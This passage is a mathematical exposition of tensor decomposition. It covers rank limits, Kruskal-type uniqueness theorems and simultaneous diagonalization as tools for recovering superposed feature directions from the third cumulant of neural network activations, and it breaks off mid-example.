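# Rank limits in random tensor decomposition and the recovery of features from activation moments

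## From feature directions to a moment tensor

Tensor decomposition means writing a multi-way array of numbers as a sum of simple arrays, each built from a single vector, and finding those vectors. Statisticians use it to fit models with hidden causes. They average products of the observed variables, arrange the averages in an array, and decompose the array to find the hidden causes. The same problem arises in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained neural networks work inside. Many researchers in the field suspect that a layer of a network stores far more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has neurons, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's outputs. An array of averages computed from those outputs is then a sum of simple arrays built from these directions. Mathematical results on tensor decomposition therefore bear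 on how many directions anyone could recover, and on how many a computer could recover in a reasonable time.

### Activations as sparse sums of directions

For one input, a layer with $n$ neurons outputs $n$ numbers. Together they make up the activation, a point $x$ in $n$-dimensional space. The sparse linear model writes it as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{r} s_j\, a_j .$$

The vectors $a_1,\dots,a_r$ are the feature directions. They are the same for every input, but the coefficients $s_j$ vary. If feature 17 is "written in French", then $s_{17}$ is positive on French text and zero elsewhere. "Sparse" means that nearly all the $s_j$ are zero on any one input.

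Within this model, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) separates the claim that activations decompose into features one can understand independently from the claim that each feature is a direction. Part of its evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Neither claim is exact for a real network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equals sign with an approximate equality and adds a residual for whatever the features miss. The derivations below treat the equation as exact.

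The number of features $r$ may exceed $n$, even though an $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Interpretability researchers began to suspect this because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation they call superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. The overlap can be small because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $n$. In 4096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of magnitude around $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. If 40 features of strength 1 are active, projecting the activation onto the direction of an inactive feature gives about $\sqrt{40}/64 \approx 0.1$. The same projection for an active feature gives about 1, so a simple threshold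 can separate them. The threshold would fail with thousands of features active at once, so the argument requires sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues also observed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

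This shows that training can produce $r > n$, but it gives no estimate of $r$ in a language model. Neurons that respond to several features are also weaker evidence for $r > n$ than they seem. Shi and colleagues take two features stored along two perpendicular neuron axes and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but there are still only two features in two dimensions. The expectation that $r$ greatly exceeds $n$ in large models rests mostly on the idea that language has more things worth representing than a layer has neurons, and on the interpretable directions that sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions) continue to find. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the claim that features outnumber dimensions is part of the hypothesis that motivates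 the method.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which three colours are stored in a plane at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with red at $(1,0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and blue at $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A dark red with intensities $(\tfrac13,0,0)$ and a salmon pink with intensities $(1,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ both map to the point $(\tfrac13,0)$. If at most two colours may be present at a time, each point corresponds to only one set of intensities.

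In that example the three directions are known. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when known directions are spread out evenly enough, one matrix multiplication, a constant shift and a cut-off at zero identify exactly which features are active with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order $n/\log r$. For a trained network, we have only $N$ sampled activations and don't know the $a_j$, the $s_j$ or $r$. Reconstructing the activations accurately is not enough to identify the directions, as Shi and colleagues stress, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same data.

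Finding the directions is a separate problem from finding the coefficients, and it can be easier. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) studies the same equation with independent coefficients and no sparsity. When $r$ exceeds $n$, no map can recover the coefficients from $x$, but the distribution of $x$ can still determine every $a_j$ up to order and scale.

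### What second moments leave open

The first statistic to try is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. If the coefficients are independent and $s_j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j^2\, a_j a_j^{\top}.$$

Every feature direction contributes a term to the matrix, but the matrix does not contain enough information to recover the directions. This is true even for $n = 4096$, where the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the problem already appears in two dimensions.

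Take two features of variance 1 along the axes, $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0,1)$. Their covariance is the identity matrix. Now take instead $b_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The two terms are

$$b_1b_1^{\top} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_2b_2^{\top} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and they too add up to the identity. Any other angle gives the same sum. In general, put the vectors $\sigma_j a_j$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $B$, so that $C = BB^{\top}$. For every orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection), $(BQ)(BQ)^{\top} = BB^{\top}$, and the columns of $BQ$ explain the covariance exactly as well as the true ones.

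This is the rotation problem, which is much older than neural networks. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann, 2017) illustrates it with the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 tried to explain a table of students' test scores by two hidden abilities. The table is the product of a students-by-abilities matrix and an abilities-by-tests matrix. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors can give different "abilities" that fit equally well.

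When there are more features than dimensions, the covariance does not even determine the number of features. For the three colours, the sum of the $a_j a_j^{\top}$ is $\tfrac32$ times the identity. Three independent colour features of variance $v$ therefore have the same covariance matrix as two independent perpendicular features of variance $\tfrac32 v$. Even infinite data would not let us tell the two models apart by covariance.

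Identifying the directions requires information beyond the covariance, and Gaussian coefficients provide none. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) note in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* that when $r = n$ and the coefficients are Gaussian, the whole distribution of $x$ determines the directions only up to a rotation. A coefficient that is zero on almost every input is very far from Gaussian, and higher moments reflect the difference.

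### The third cumulant tensor

Write $\mu$ for the mean activation. The third cumulant tensor $K$ holds, for every triple of neurons, the average product of their deviations from the mean:

$$K_{ikl} = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_k-\mu_k)(x_l-\mu_l)\big].$$

The third-moment tensor is an $n \times n \times n$ array. Its entries do not depend on the order of the indices, so about a sixth of them are distinct, or roughly 11.5 billion for $n = 4096$.

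To see what $K$ contains, write $\tilde s_j = s_j - \mathbb{E}[s_j]$ for the centred coefficients, so that $x - \mu = \sum_j \tilde s_j a_j$. Substituting this three times gives

$$K_{ikl} = \sum_{j,\,j',\,j''} (a_j)_i\,(a_{j'})_k\,(a_{j''})_l\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde s_j\, \tilde s_{j'}\, \tilde s_{j''}\big].$$

There are $r^3$ terms, and independence removes nearly all of them. When $j$, $j'$ and $j''$ all differ, the expectation factors into three means, each of them zero. When two agree and one differs, it factors into a variance times the mean of the odd one out, which is again zero. Only the $r$ terms with $j = j' = j''$ survive:

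$$K = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \kappa_j\; a_j^{\otimes 3}, \qquad \kappa_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde s_j^{\,3}\big].$$

Here $a^{\otimes 3}$ is the array whose $(i,k,l)$ entry is $a_i a_k a_l$, and $\kappa_j$ is the third cumulant of the $j$-th coefficient. Wang and Seigal state the formula for any order $d$, using $a_j^{\otimes d}$ and the $d$-th cumulant of $s_j$. Centring matters because sparse coefficients that are never negative have positive means, so the plain average of $x_i x_k x_l$ would include products of the mean with the covariance, which do not have the form $\kappa_j a_j^{\otimes 3}$.

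The simplest sparse coefficient is a switch: it equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p$. With probability $p$ it sits $1-p$ above the mean, and with probability $1-p$ it sits $p$ below, so

$$\kappa = p(1-p)^3 - (1-p)p^3 = p(1-p)\big[(1-p)^2 - p^2\big] = p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

For a feature active on 1% of inputs, $\kappa$ is 0.0097. When $p$ is small, $\kappa$ is close to $p$, so the term for a feature that fires on 0.01% of inputs has about a hundredth of the weight of the term for one that fires on 1%. At $p = \tfrac12$ the switch is symmetric about its mean, so $\kappa$ is zero and the feature drops out of $K$. The same happens to any feature whose coefficient takes positive and negative values symmetrically, and recovering such features requires the fourth-order tensor.

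$K$ changes under the rotation that left the covariance unchanged. With $\kappa = 1$, the axis-aligned pair has $K_{111} = 1$ and $K_{122} = 0$, while the pair turned by 45 degrees has $K_{111} = K_{122} = 1/\sqrt2$. $K$ also distinguishes the three colours from the two perpendicular features. Setting the first two indices of $a^{\otimes 3}$ equal and summing over them gives the vector $|a|^2 a$. These vectors cancel for the colour triangle with equal $\kappa_j$, because the three directions add to zero, but they cannot cancel for two perpendicular features with nonzero $\kappa_j$.

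Rabanser and colleagues explain why a third index helps so much. With the last index $l$ fixed, the $n \times n$ slice of $K$ is $\sum_j \kappa_j (a_j)_l\, a_j a_j^{\top}$. Each slice alone has the rotation problem. But all $n$ slices (4096 in the example) are weighted sums of the same $r$ matrices $a_j a_j^{\top}$, so an alternative set of directions would have to work for every slice at once.

Adding independent Gaussian noise to the activation changes $C$ but not $K$, because the cumulants of independent vectors add and those of a Gaussian are zero from third order on. This holds for the exact tensor. An estimate from $N$ samples has sampling error, and how large $N$ must be is a separate problem.

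A small ambiguity always remains. Doubling $a_j$ and halving $s_j$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so no method can recover the length of $a_j$. The numbering of the features is also arbitrary.

The most doubtful assumption is independence, which the derivation used to eliminate every mixed term. Features of real text surely are not all independent, since a feature for French and one for Paris will tend to occur together. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that for $r = n$ the directions can still be identified under much weaker assumptions than independence, but $K$ then has terms beyond the $r$ in the formula.

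### Rank, and two meanings of "can be found"

An array $a \otimes b \otimes c$, with entries $a_i b_k c_l$, has rank one. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one arrays that add up to it, so the formula for $K$ shows that its rank is at most $r$. Tensor decomposition means finding the vectors that make up the rank-one terms, which are usually called components. For a tensor from activations, the components are the feature directions. The problem is overcomplete when $r > n$.

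Unlike matrices, tensors of order three can have rank well above $n$. An $n \times n \times n$ tensor consists of $n$ slices, each a matrix of rank at most $n$, so its rank is at most $n^2$, as Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) explain in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*. If a network stored more than $n^2$ features, a sum with fewer terms would also produce $K$, and a search for the shortest decomposition would not recover the features.

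Below that ceiling, recovery can fail in two ways. The tensor may have several decompositions into $r$ terms, in which case no amount of computation can determine which one is right. If it has only one, the components are identifiable, but finding them may still take too long. Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. This standard is generous, since just reading every entry of $K$ takes $n^3$ steps, about 69 billion for $n = 4096$. But the alternative is usually an exponential search, and no machine could carry out $2^{4096}$ steps.

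The general problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every tensor is unlikely to exist. Such an algorithm would also solve a large class of other problems believed to be intractable. Theorems therefore restrict the components, usually in one of two ways. Results for generic components hold for all choices outside a set of measure zero, which includes the choices where two components are parallel. Results for random components assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. Randomness is a much stronger assumption, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, while generic ones can be close together.

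It is unclear which assumption better fits a trained network. The regular pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is neither random nor generic, since it is one of the exceptional arrangements. Feature directions in large models may also be structured, which could make algorithms that rely on near-perpendicularity work less well.

For random components, the decomposition is unique for $r$ up to a constant times $n^2$, but the known polynomial-time algorithms stop near $n^{3/2}$ (Wein, 2022, *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*). A range like this, where the data determine the answer but no known fast algorithm finds it, is called a statistical-computational gap. Such gaps are common in high-dimensional statistics and may reflect a real barrier or a lack of ideas. Wein proves that a broad class of algorithms, low-degree polynomials, fails beyond $n^{3/2}$,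 which is the main reason to suspect a barrier here. For generic components, the known fast algorithms stop much earlier, just short of $2n$.

The running example from here on is a layer with $n = 4096$, a common width in language models of moderate size.

| Result for order-3 tensors | Number of components $r$ | At $n = 4096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithms, generic components | just under $2n$ | 8,192 |
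| Fast algorithms, random components | about $n^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors | 262,144 |
| Unique decomposition, generic or random components | up to a constant times $n^2$ | 16,777,216 times the constant |

The last column is only a guide to scale. The theorems hold as $n$ grows without limit, and they leave out constants and powers of $\log n$, which matter at this size. The natural logarithm of 4096 is about 8.3, and dividing 262,144 by its square gives roughly 3,800, which is less than $n$. The analysis also tends to assume terms of nearly equal size, as Wein's does, whereas the weights $\kappa_j$ of real features would vary with how often each one fires.

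If we know the exact tensor $K$ for such a layer, for which $r$ does $K$ determine the feature directions, and for which $r$ could a computer find them quickly?

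## Uniqueness theorems: how many components a tensor determines

The exact tensor $K$ determines the feature directions if no other set of $r$ directions gives the same tensor, whatever the weights. Joseph Kruskal proved the classical uniqueness theorem in 1977. His condition uses a stricter measure of linear independence than ordinary rank.

### Kruskal's theorem

The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest number $k$ such that every $k$ vectors on the list are linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only that some $k$ of them be independent. If two vectors on a list of 1001 nonzero vectors are parallel, the list can still have rank 1000, but its Kruskal rank is 1.

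For a general order-3 tensor $T = \sum_{j=1}^r a_j \otimes b_j \otimes c_j$, let $k_1, k_2, k_3$ be the Kruskal ranks of the three lists of vectors. Kruskal's theorem is that if

$$k_1 + k_2 + k_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then $T$ has rank $r$, and every decomposition into $r$ terms consists of the same rank-one terms in some order. In an activation tensor the three lists coincide up to scale, so the condition becomes $3k \ge 2r+2$.

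The smallest interesting case is the pair of perpendicular features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which a covariance matrix cannot tell from the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Here $k=2$ and $r=2$, so the condition holds with equality. With $\kappa_1=\kappa_2=1$, the two slices of $K$ are

$$S_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two other directions $b_1, b_2$ with weights $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$ give the same slices. They must be independent, because $S_1+S_2$ has rank 2. The first slice is then $\lambda_1 (b_1)_1\, b_1b_1^\top + \lambda_2 (b_2)_1\, b_2b_2^\top$, and since $S_1$ has rank 1, one of the two coefficients must be zero. If the second is zero, $b_2$ has first coordinate zero and lies along $(0,1)$, and $b_1$ must lie along $(1,0)$, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the original features.

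A similar argument works whenever the $a_j$ are independent, the $b_j$ are independent and no two $c_j$ are parallel. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2009) builds its proof on this case. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices with columns $a_j$ and $b_j$, which we can take to be square. Every weighted sum of slices has the form $ADB^\top$ with $D$ diagonal, so multiplying one such sum by the inverse of another gives $A(DD'^{-1})A^{-1}$. The $a_j$ are eigenvectors of this matrix, which is computable from $T$, and any other decomposition must also give eigenvectors of it. Because no two $c_j$ are parallel, some choice of weights makes the eigenvalues distinct, which fixes the eigenvectors up to scale. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (Koiran and Oliveira, 2025) explains that if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are parallel,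 their two terms merge into a rank-2 matrix times one vector, and that matrix has the usual rotation problem.

With more components than dimensions, the $a_j$ cannot be independent, so Rhodes first removes some of them. Let $s_i = r-k_i$ be the shortfall of the $i$-th list. Kruskal's condition is then $s_1+s_2+s_3 \le r-2$, and proving the case of equality is enough. Rhodes multiplies the tensor along its first index by a matrix that sends $s_2$ of the $a_j$ to zero, and along its second by one that sends $s_1$ of the $b_j$ to zero, with the two matrices removing disjoint sets of terms. A third matrix removes $s_1+s_2$ terms of the alternative decomposition. Both sides now have $s_3+2$ terms, and the remaining $a_j$ and $b_j$ are independent, so the eigenvector argument applies. It shows that some small group of true components has the same span as a group of alternative ones. Projecting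 out that span leaves a shorter decomposition that still meets the condition, and induction on $r$ completes the proof.

For example, the four coordinate vectors in four dimensions and $(1,1,1,1)$ form an overcomplete set. Any four of these five vectors are independent, so $k=4$ and $3k = 12 = 2\cdot5+2$. Their third-order tensor therefore determines all five.

Since $k$ cannot exceed $n$, the theorem applies only up to $r = (3n-2)/2$. For $n=4096$ that is 6143 components, about 1.5 per dimension.

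The three colours stored in a plane exceed this ceiling, which is 2 for $n=2$, and uniqueness fails for them. With every $\kappa_j=1$, the colour triangle has $K_{111}=\tfrac34$, $K_{122}=-\tfrac34$ and $K_{112}=K_{222}=0$. Three features along $(1,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with weights $\tfrac32$, $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac38$, give the same entries. Red's direction is unchanged, but green's and blue's are different. Replacing $(-1,\pm1)$ by $(-1,\pm t)$, with suitable weights, gives the same tensor for any $t>0$. The third cumulant tensor distinguishes the colours from two perpendicular features, but it does not determine the colours.

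A decomposition that fails the condition may still be unique. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that several inequalities in the proof are far from sharp. However, no weaker condition on the Kruskal ranks alone guarantees uniqueness, because Harm Derksen found tensors with $k_1+k_2+k_3 = 2r+1$ and more than one decomposition.

### A condition on every subset

Even one small group of dependent directions lowers the Kruskal rank of the whole list. For example, the six standard basis vectors in six dimensions and the sum of the first four make seven vectors with Kruskal rank 4, and $3\cdot4=12$ is less than the required $2\cdot7+2=16$.

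Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, replaced the single inequality by one for each subset $S$ of at least two components. If $d_i^S$ is the ordinary rank of the $i$-th list restricted to $S$, they require

$$d_1^S + d_2^S + d_3^S \ge 2|S| + 2 .$$

The seven vectors satisfy this condition. A subset $S$ that doesn't contain the whole dependent group has rank $|S|$, and $3|S| \ge 2|S|+2$ whenever $|S|\ge2$. A subset that contains the group has rank $|S|-1$, and $3(|S|-1) \ge 2|S|+2$ because it has at least five members. Kruskal's condition implies this one.

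The proof also shows where $2r+2$ comes from. Suppose $T$ has two decompositions of at most $r$ terms each. The terms of the first and the negatives of the terms of the second form a pool of at most $2r$ rank-one arrays that sum to zero, so the pool's span has dimension at most $2r-1$. Lovitz and Petrov prove that if the span has dimension at most $d_1+d_2+d_3-3$, the pool splits into two groups whose spans share only the zero tensor. The inequality $2r+2 \le d_1+d_2+d_3$ guarantees this bound. Each group must then sum to zero. The subset condition allows the splitting to continue until each group contains one term from the first decomposition and the negative of one from the second. These cancel, so the two decompositions have the same terms.

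Checking Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, but Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, shows that the Lovitz-Petrov condition can be checked in polynomial time. Lovitz and Petrov had judged the two about equally hard to check, since both seemed to require going through all subsets. Their condition depends on the minimum over $S$ of the sum of the three ranks minus $2|S|$. This function is submodular, meaning that adding a vector to a set never increases it by more than adding the same vector to a subset of that set. Standard algorithms minimise such functions in polynomial time, and one run for each pair of components is enough. Sivan also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the components under either condition. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (2026) had earlier given a slower one in *An Algorithmic Proof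 of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*.

For $n\times n\times n$ tensors, the new condition covers more arrangements of directions than the old one but gives the same upper limit on their number. Each of the three ranks is at most $n$, so applying the condition to the full set of components requires $3n \ge 2r+2$, which again gives $r \le 6143$ for $n = 4096$. Kothari and colleagues proved the first explicit uniqueness theorem that goes beyond $3n/2$ components. Its conditions hold for generic components when $r$ is up to just under $2n$.

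### Generic components, up to order $n^2$

A uniqueness theorem can cover many more components if it only needs to hold for almost all choices of them. Koiran and Oliveira say that a property holds generically if there is a nonzero polynomial in the coordinates such that the property holds wherever the polynomial is not zero.

Counting slices showed that any $n\times n\times n$ tensor has rank at most $n^2$. Counting parameters gives a tighter limit on how many terms a unique decomposition can have. Each rank-one term has $3n-2$ free parameters, which is $3n$ coordinates minus two because scale can move between the vectors. The tensor has $n^3$ entries, so a decomposition into $r$ terms has more unknowns than equations when $r(3n-2)$ exceeds $n^3$, and decompositions then come in continuous families. This happens near $r = n^2/3$. For $n=4096$, it happens when $r$ exceeds 5,593,315.

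Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2013), in *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors*, proved that uniqueness holds almost all the way to that point. For $n\ge4$, a general tensor of rank

$$r \le \frac{n^3}{3n-2} - n$$

has only one decomposition into $r$ terms. At $n=4096$ the bound is 5,589,219, so the theorem leaves about four thousand values of $r$ undecided below the parameter count. Wein and Kothari and colleagues rely on this work when they put uniqueness at a constant times $n^2$, and for tensors without symmetry the constant is about one third.

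The proof uses the tangent space at each rank-one tensor, which contains the directions in which the tensor can begin to move while keeping rank one. If the span of the tangent spaces at $r$ rank-one tensors does not contain the tangent space at any other rank-one tensor, then a general sum of $r$ rank-one tensors has a unique decomposition. Checking this condition for one well-chosen set of $r$ rank-one tensors proves uniqueness for almost all such sums. Bocci and colleagues construct such a set by splitting off one coordinate of the third index.

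Parameter counting alone does not reliably predict uniqueness. A general $4\times4\times4$ tensor of rank 6 has exactly two decompositions, although six terms have only $6\cdot10=60$ parameters and the tensor has 64 entries. Such exceptions seem to be rare, and Bocci and colleagues confirmed by computer that the list of them is complete for tensors with at most 100 entries, apart from very elongated shapes, which they treat separately. Later papers reduced most of the problem to a question about dimension. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (2019) proves, under mild hypotheses, that decompositions are unique when sums of $r$ terms fill as many dimensions as the count predicts, and *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) does the same for a wide class of geometric settings.

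### The symmetric case

An activation tensor has the form $\sum_j \kappa_j a_j^{\otimes3}$, with the same vector in all three positions. Such tensors are a measure-zero subset of all $n\times n\times n$ tensors, so the generic theorem above does not cover them. They also have only $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ distinct entries. Each term has $n$ parameters, since the weight $\kappa_j$ can be absorbed into the length of $a_j$. Parameter counting therefore allows $r$ up to $(n+1)(n+2)/6$, which is half the earlier figure.

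*On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2015) proves that a general symmetric $n \times n \times n$ tensor whose rank $r$ is below the parameter count $(n+1)(n+2)/6$ has exactly one decomposition into $r$ symmetric terms, except when $n=6$ and $r=9$, where it has two. For $n=4096$, the theorem covers every $r$ up to 2,798,250, or about 683 features per dimension.

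Both generic theorems are stated over the complex numbers, but they also apply to real directions because a nonzero polynomial vanishes only on a measure-zero set of real points. Directions drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the sphere, are therefore identifiable with probability one in this range.

The feature directions in a trained network, however, may well be exceptional. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks stored features as opposite pairs and as pentagons. If two features point in opposite directions and have equal $\kappa_j$, their terms $a^{\otimes3}$ and $(-a)^{\otimes3}$ cancel. The terms of a regular pentagon with equal weights also cancel. Evaluated on a unit vector at angle $\theta$ in the pentagon's plane, their sum is proportional to $\sum_j\cos^3(\theta-\theta_j)$. Since $\cos^3\varphi = \tfrac14(3\cos\varphi+\cos3\varphi)$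 and both parts sum to zero over five equally spaced angles, the pentagon's tensor is zero. If a layer stored its features in separate pentagons of this kind, its third cumulant tensor would contain no information about them. With unequal weights a pentagon's tensor would not be zero, but its four distinct entries would still be too few to determine five directions in one plane. Chiantini and colleagues give a test for whether a particular decomposition is unique, so one can check a proposed set of directions instead of assuming that it is generic.

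### Estimated tensors

None of the uniqueness proofs for generic components produces the components, and all of them take $K$ as exact. An estimate from finitely many activations is only close to $K$, and closeness is delicate for tensors. For any vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{(a+\varepsilon b)^{\otimes3} - a^{\otimes3}}{\varepsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; a\otimes a\otimes b + a\otimes b\otimes a + b\otimes a\otimes a \quad\text{as } \varepsilon\to0 .$$

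If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the limit has rank 3, but sums of two terms can approximate it arbitrarily well, with the lengths of the terms growing without bound as the approximation improves. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it arbitrarily well. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) shows that border rank equals rank for tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition, so fewer terms than the rank cannot approximate them arbitrarily well.

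That result rules out approximation by fewer terms, but leaves open how far the components can move when the tensor changes slightly. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, answered this with a robust version of Kruskal's theorem. The robust Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest $k$ such that every $k$ of them form a matrix whose smallest singular value is at least $1/\tau$, so that no such set is close to dependent. If the three robust ranks add up to at least $2r+2$ and all vectors have bounded length, then any other bounded decomposition whose tensor lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original has components within $\varepsilon'$ of the true ones, where $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon'$ divided by a polynomial in $r$, $n$, $\tau$ and the length bounds. With Kruskal's own argument, $\varepsilon$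 would have to be exponentially small, because the proof is an induction of about $n$ steps and each step multiplies the error by $\tau n$. Bhaskara and colleagues found an induction in which the error does not grow from step to step.

Because the loss is polynomial, polynomially many samples suffice for $r$ up to $3n/2-1$. The guarantee is still very weak at realistic sizes, because the polynomial contains a factor $r^6$, which is about $5\times10^{22}$ at $r=6143$. This is a worst-case bound, and actual tensors may behave much better. The hypothesis is also demanding near the upper limit on $r$, where it applies to every set of 4096 directions out of 6143. There are exponentially many such sets, and even for random directions some are probably almost dependent. Bhaskara and colleagues give a search procedure for the components, but its running time is exponential in $r^2$, which here is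 about 38 million.

Less is known about stability for larger $r$. Kothari and colleagues leave the noise tolerance of their results for $r$ up to $2n$ to future work, and the generic theorems give no error bound. Numerical analysts have studied stability through condition numbers, which measure how much the rank-one terms move per unit of change in the tensor, for changes that preserve its rank. *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2019) shows that the expected condition number of random Gaussian tensors is infinite for rank 2 and, under a mild assumption, for most higher ranks. The analysis covers all ranks as the dimensions grow.

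Rare, extremely sensitive tensors can make the average condition number infinite even when a typical tensor is stable. The earlier paper *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions* (Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2018) studies a different quantity, the geometric condition number. Its average is infinite for $n_1\times n_2\times2$ tensors, but the paper gives theoretical and numerical evidence that it is finite when all three dimensions are at least 3. For feature recovery, the directions of the terms matter more than their lengths. Beltrán and colleagues also define an angular condition number, which ignores scale, and prove that its average is finite for Gaussian tensors of rank 2.

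## Algebraic algorithms for generic components, up to rank 2n

Rhodes's proof of Kruskal's theorem starts from a case in which the components are eigenvectors of a matrix that can be computed from the tensor. In that case, computing the eigenvectors recovers the components, and most of the later algebraic methods end with this computation.

### Simultaneous diagonalization

Suppose $r = n$ and the feature directions $a_1,\dots,a_r$ are linearly independent. For a vector $u$, let $K(u)$ be the sum of the slices of $K$ with weights $u_1,\dots,u_n$:

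$$K(u)=\sum_{j=1}^r \kappa_j\,(u\cdot a_j)\,a_ja_j^\top = A D_u A^\top,$$

where $A$ has the $a_j$ as its columns and $D_u$ is diagonal with entries $\kappa_j(u\cdot a_j)$. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw two random vectors $u$ and $v$, and compute $K(u)$ and $K(v)$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $K(v)K(u)^{-1}=A\,D_vD_u^{-1}A^{-1}$. They are the $a_j$, with eigenvalues $(v\cdot a_j)/(u\cdot a_j)$.
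3. With the directions known, the equation $K=\sum_j\kappa_j a_j^{\otimes3}$ is linear in the weights $\kappa_j$. Solve it.

Random $u$ and $v$ make the eigenvalues distinct with probability one. If $r<n$, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. For tensors with three different lists of vectors, *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024) describes a version with one eigenvalue problem for the $a_j$ and another for the $b_j$. Matching vectors have reciprocal eigenvalues, so the $a_j$ and $b_j$ can be paired.

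As an example, take $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(1,1)$ with both weights equal to 1. The two slices of $K$ are

$$S_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2S_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product sends $(1,0)$ to zero and leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged, so these two feature directions are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue is the direction's second coordinate divided by its first.

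On activations, the method can find the directions from two $4096\times4096$ matrices $K(u)$, without computing the 11.5 billion distinct entries of $K$. Each $K(u)$ is the average of $(u\cdot(x-\mu))\,(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top$, a covariance matrix that weights each activation by its projection onto $u$.

Most authors call this Jennrich's algorithm, after Robert Jennrich, who proved an early version of the uniqueness theorem. Koiran and Oliveira regard the name as a tribute, since the algorithm seems to have first appeared in a 1993 paper by Leurgans, Ross and Abel.

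Step 2 fails when $r$ exceeds $n$. $A$ then has more columns than rows and no inverse, so the factors $A^\top$ and $(A^\top)^{-1}$ no longer cancel. The matrix $K(u)$ may still be invertible, in which case the algorithm runs and returns the wrong vectors. Adding a third direction $(1,-1)$ to the example gives

$$S_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2S_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ \tfrac23&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

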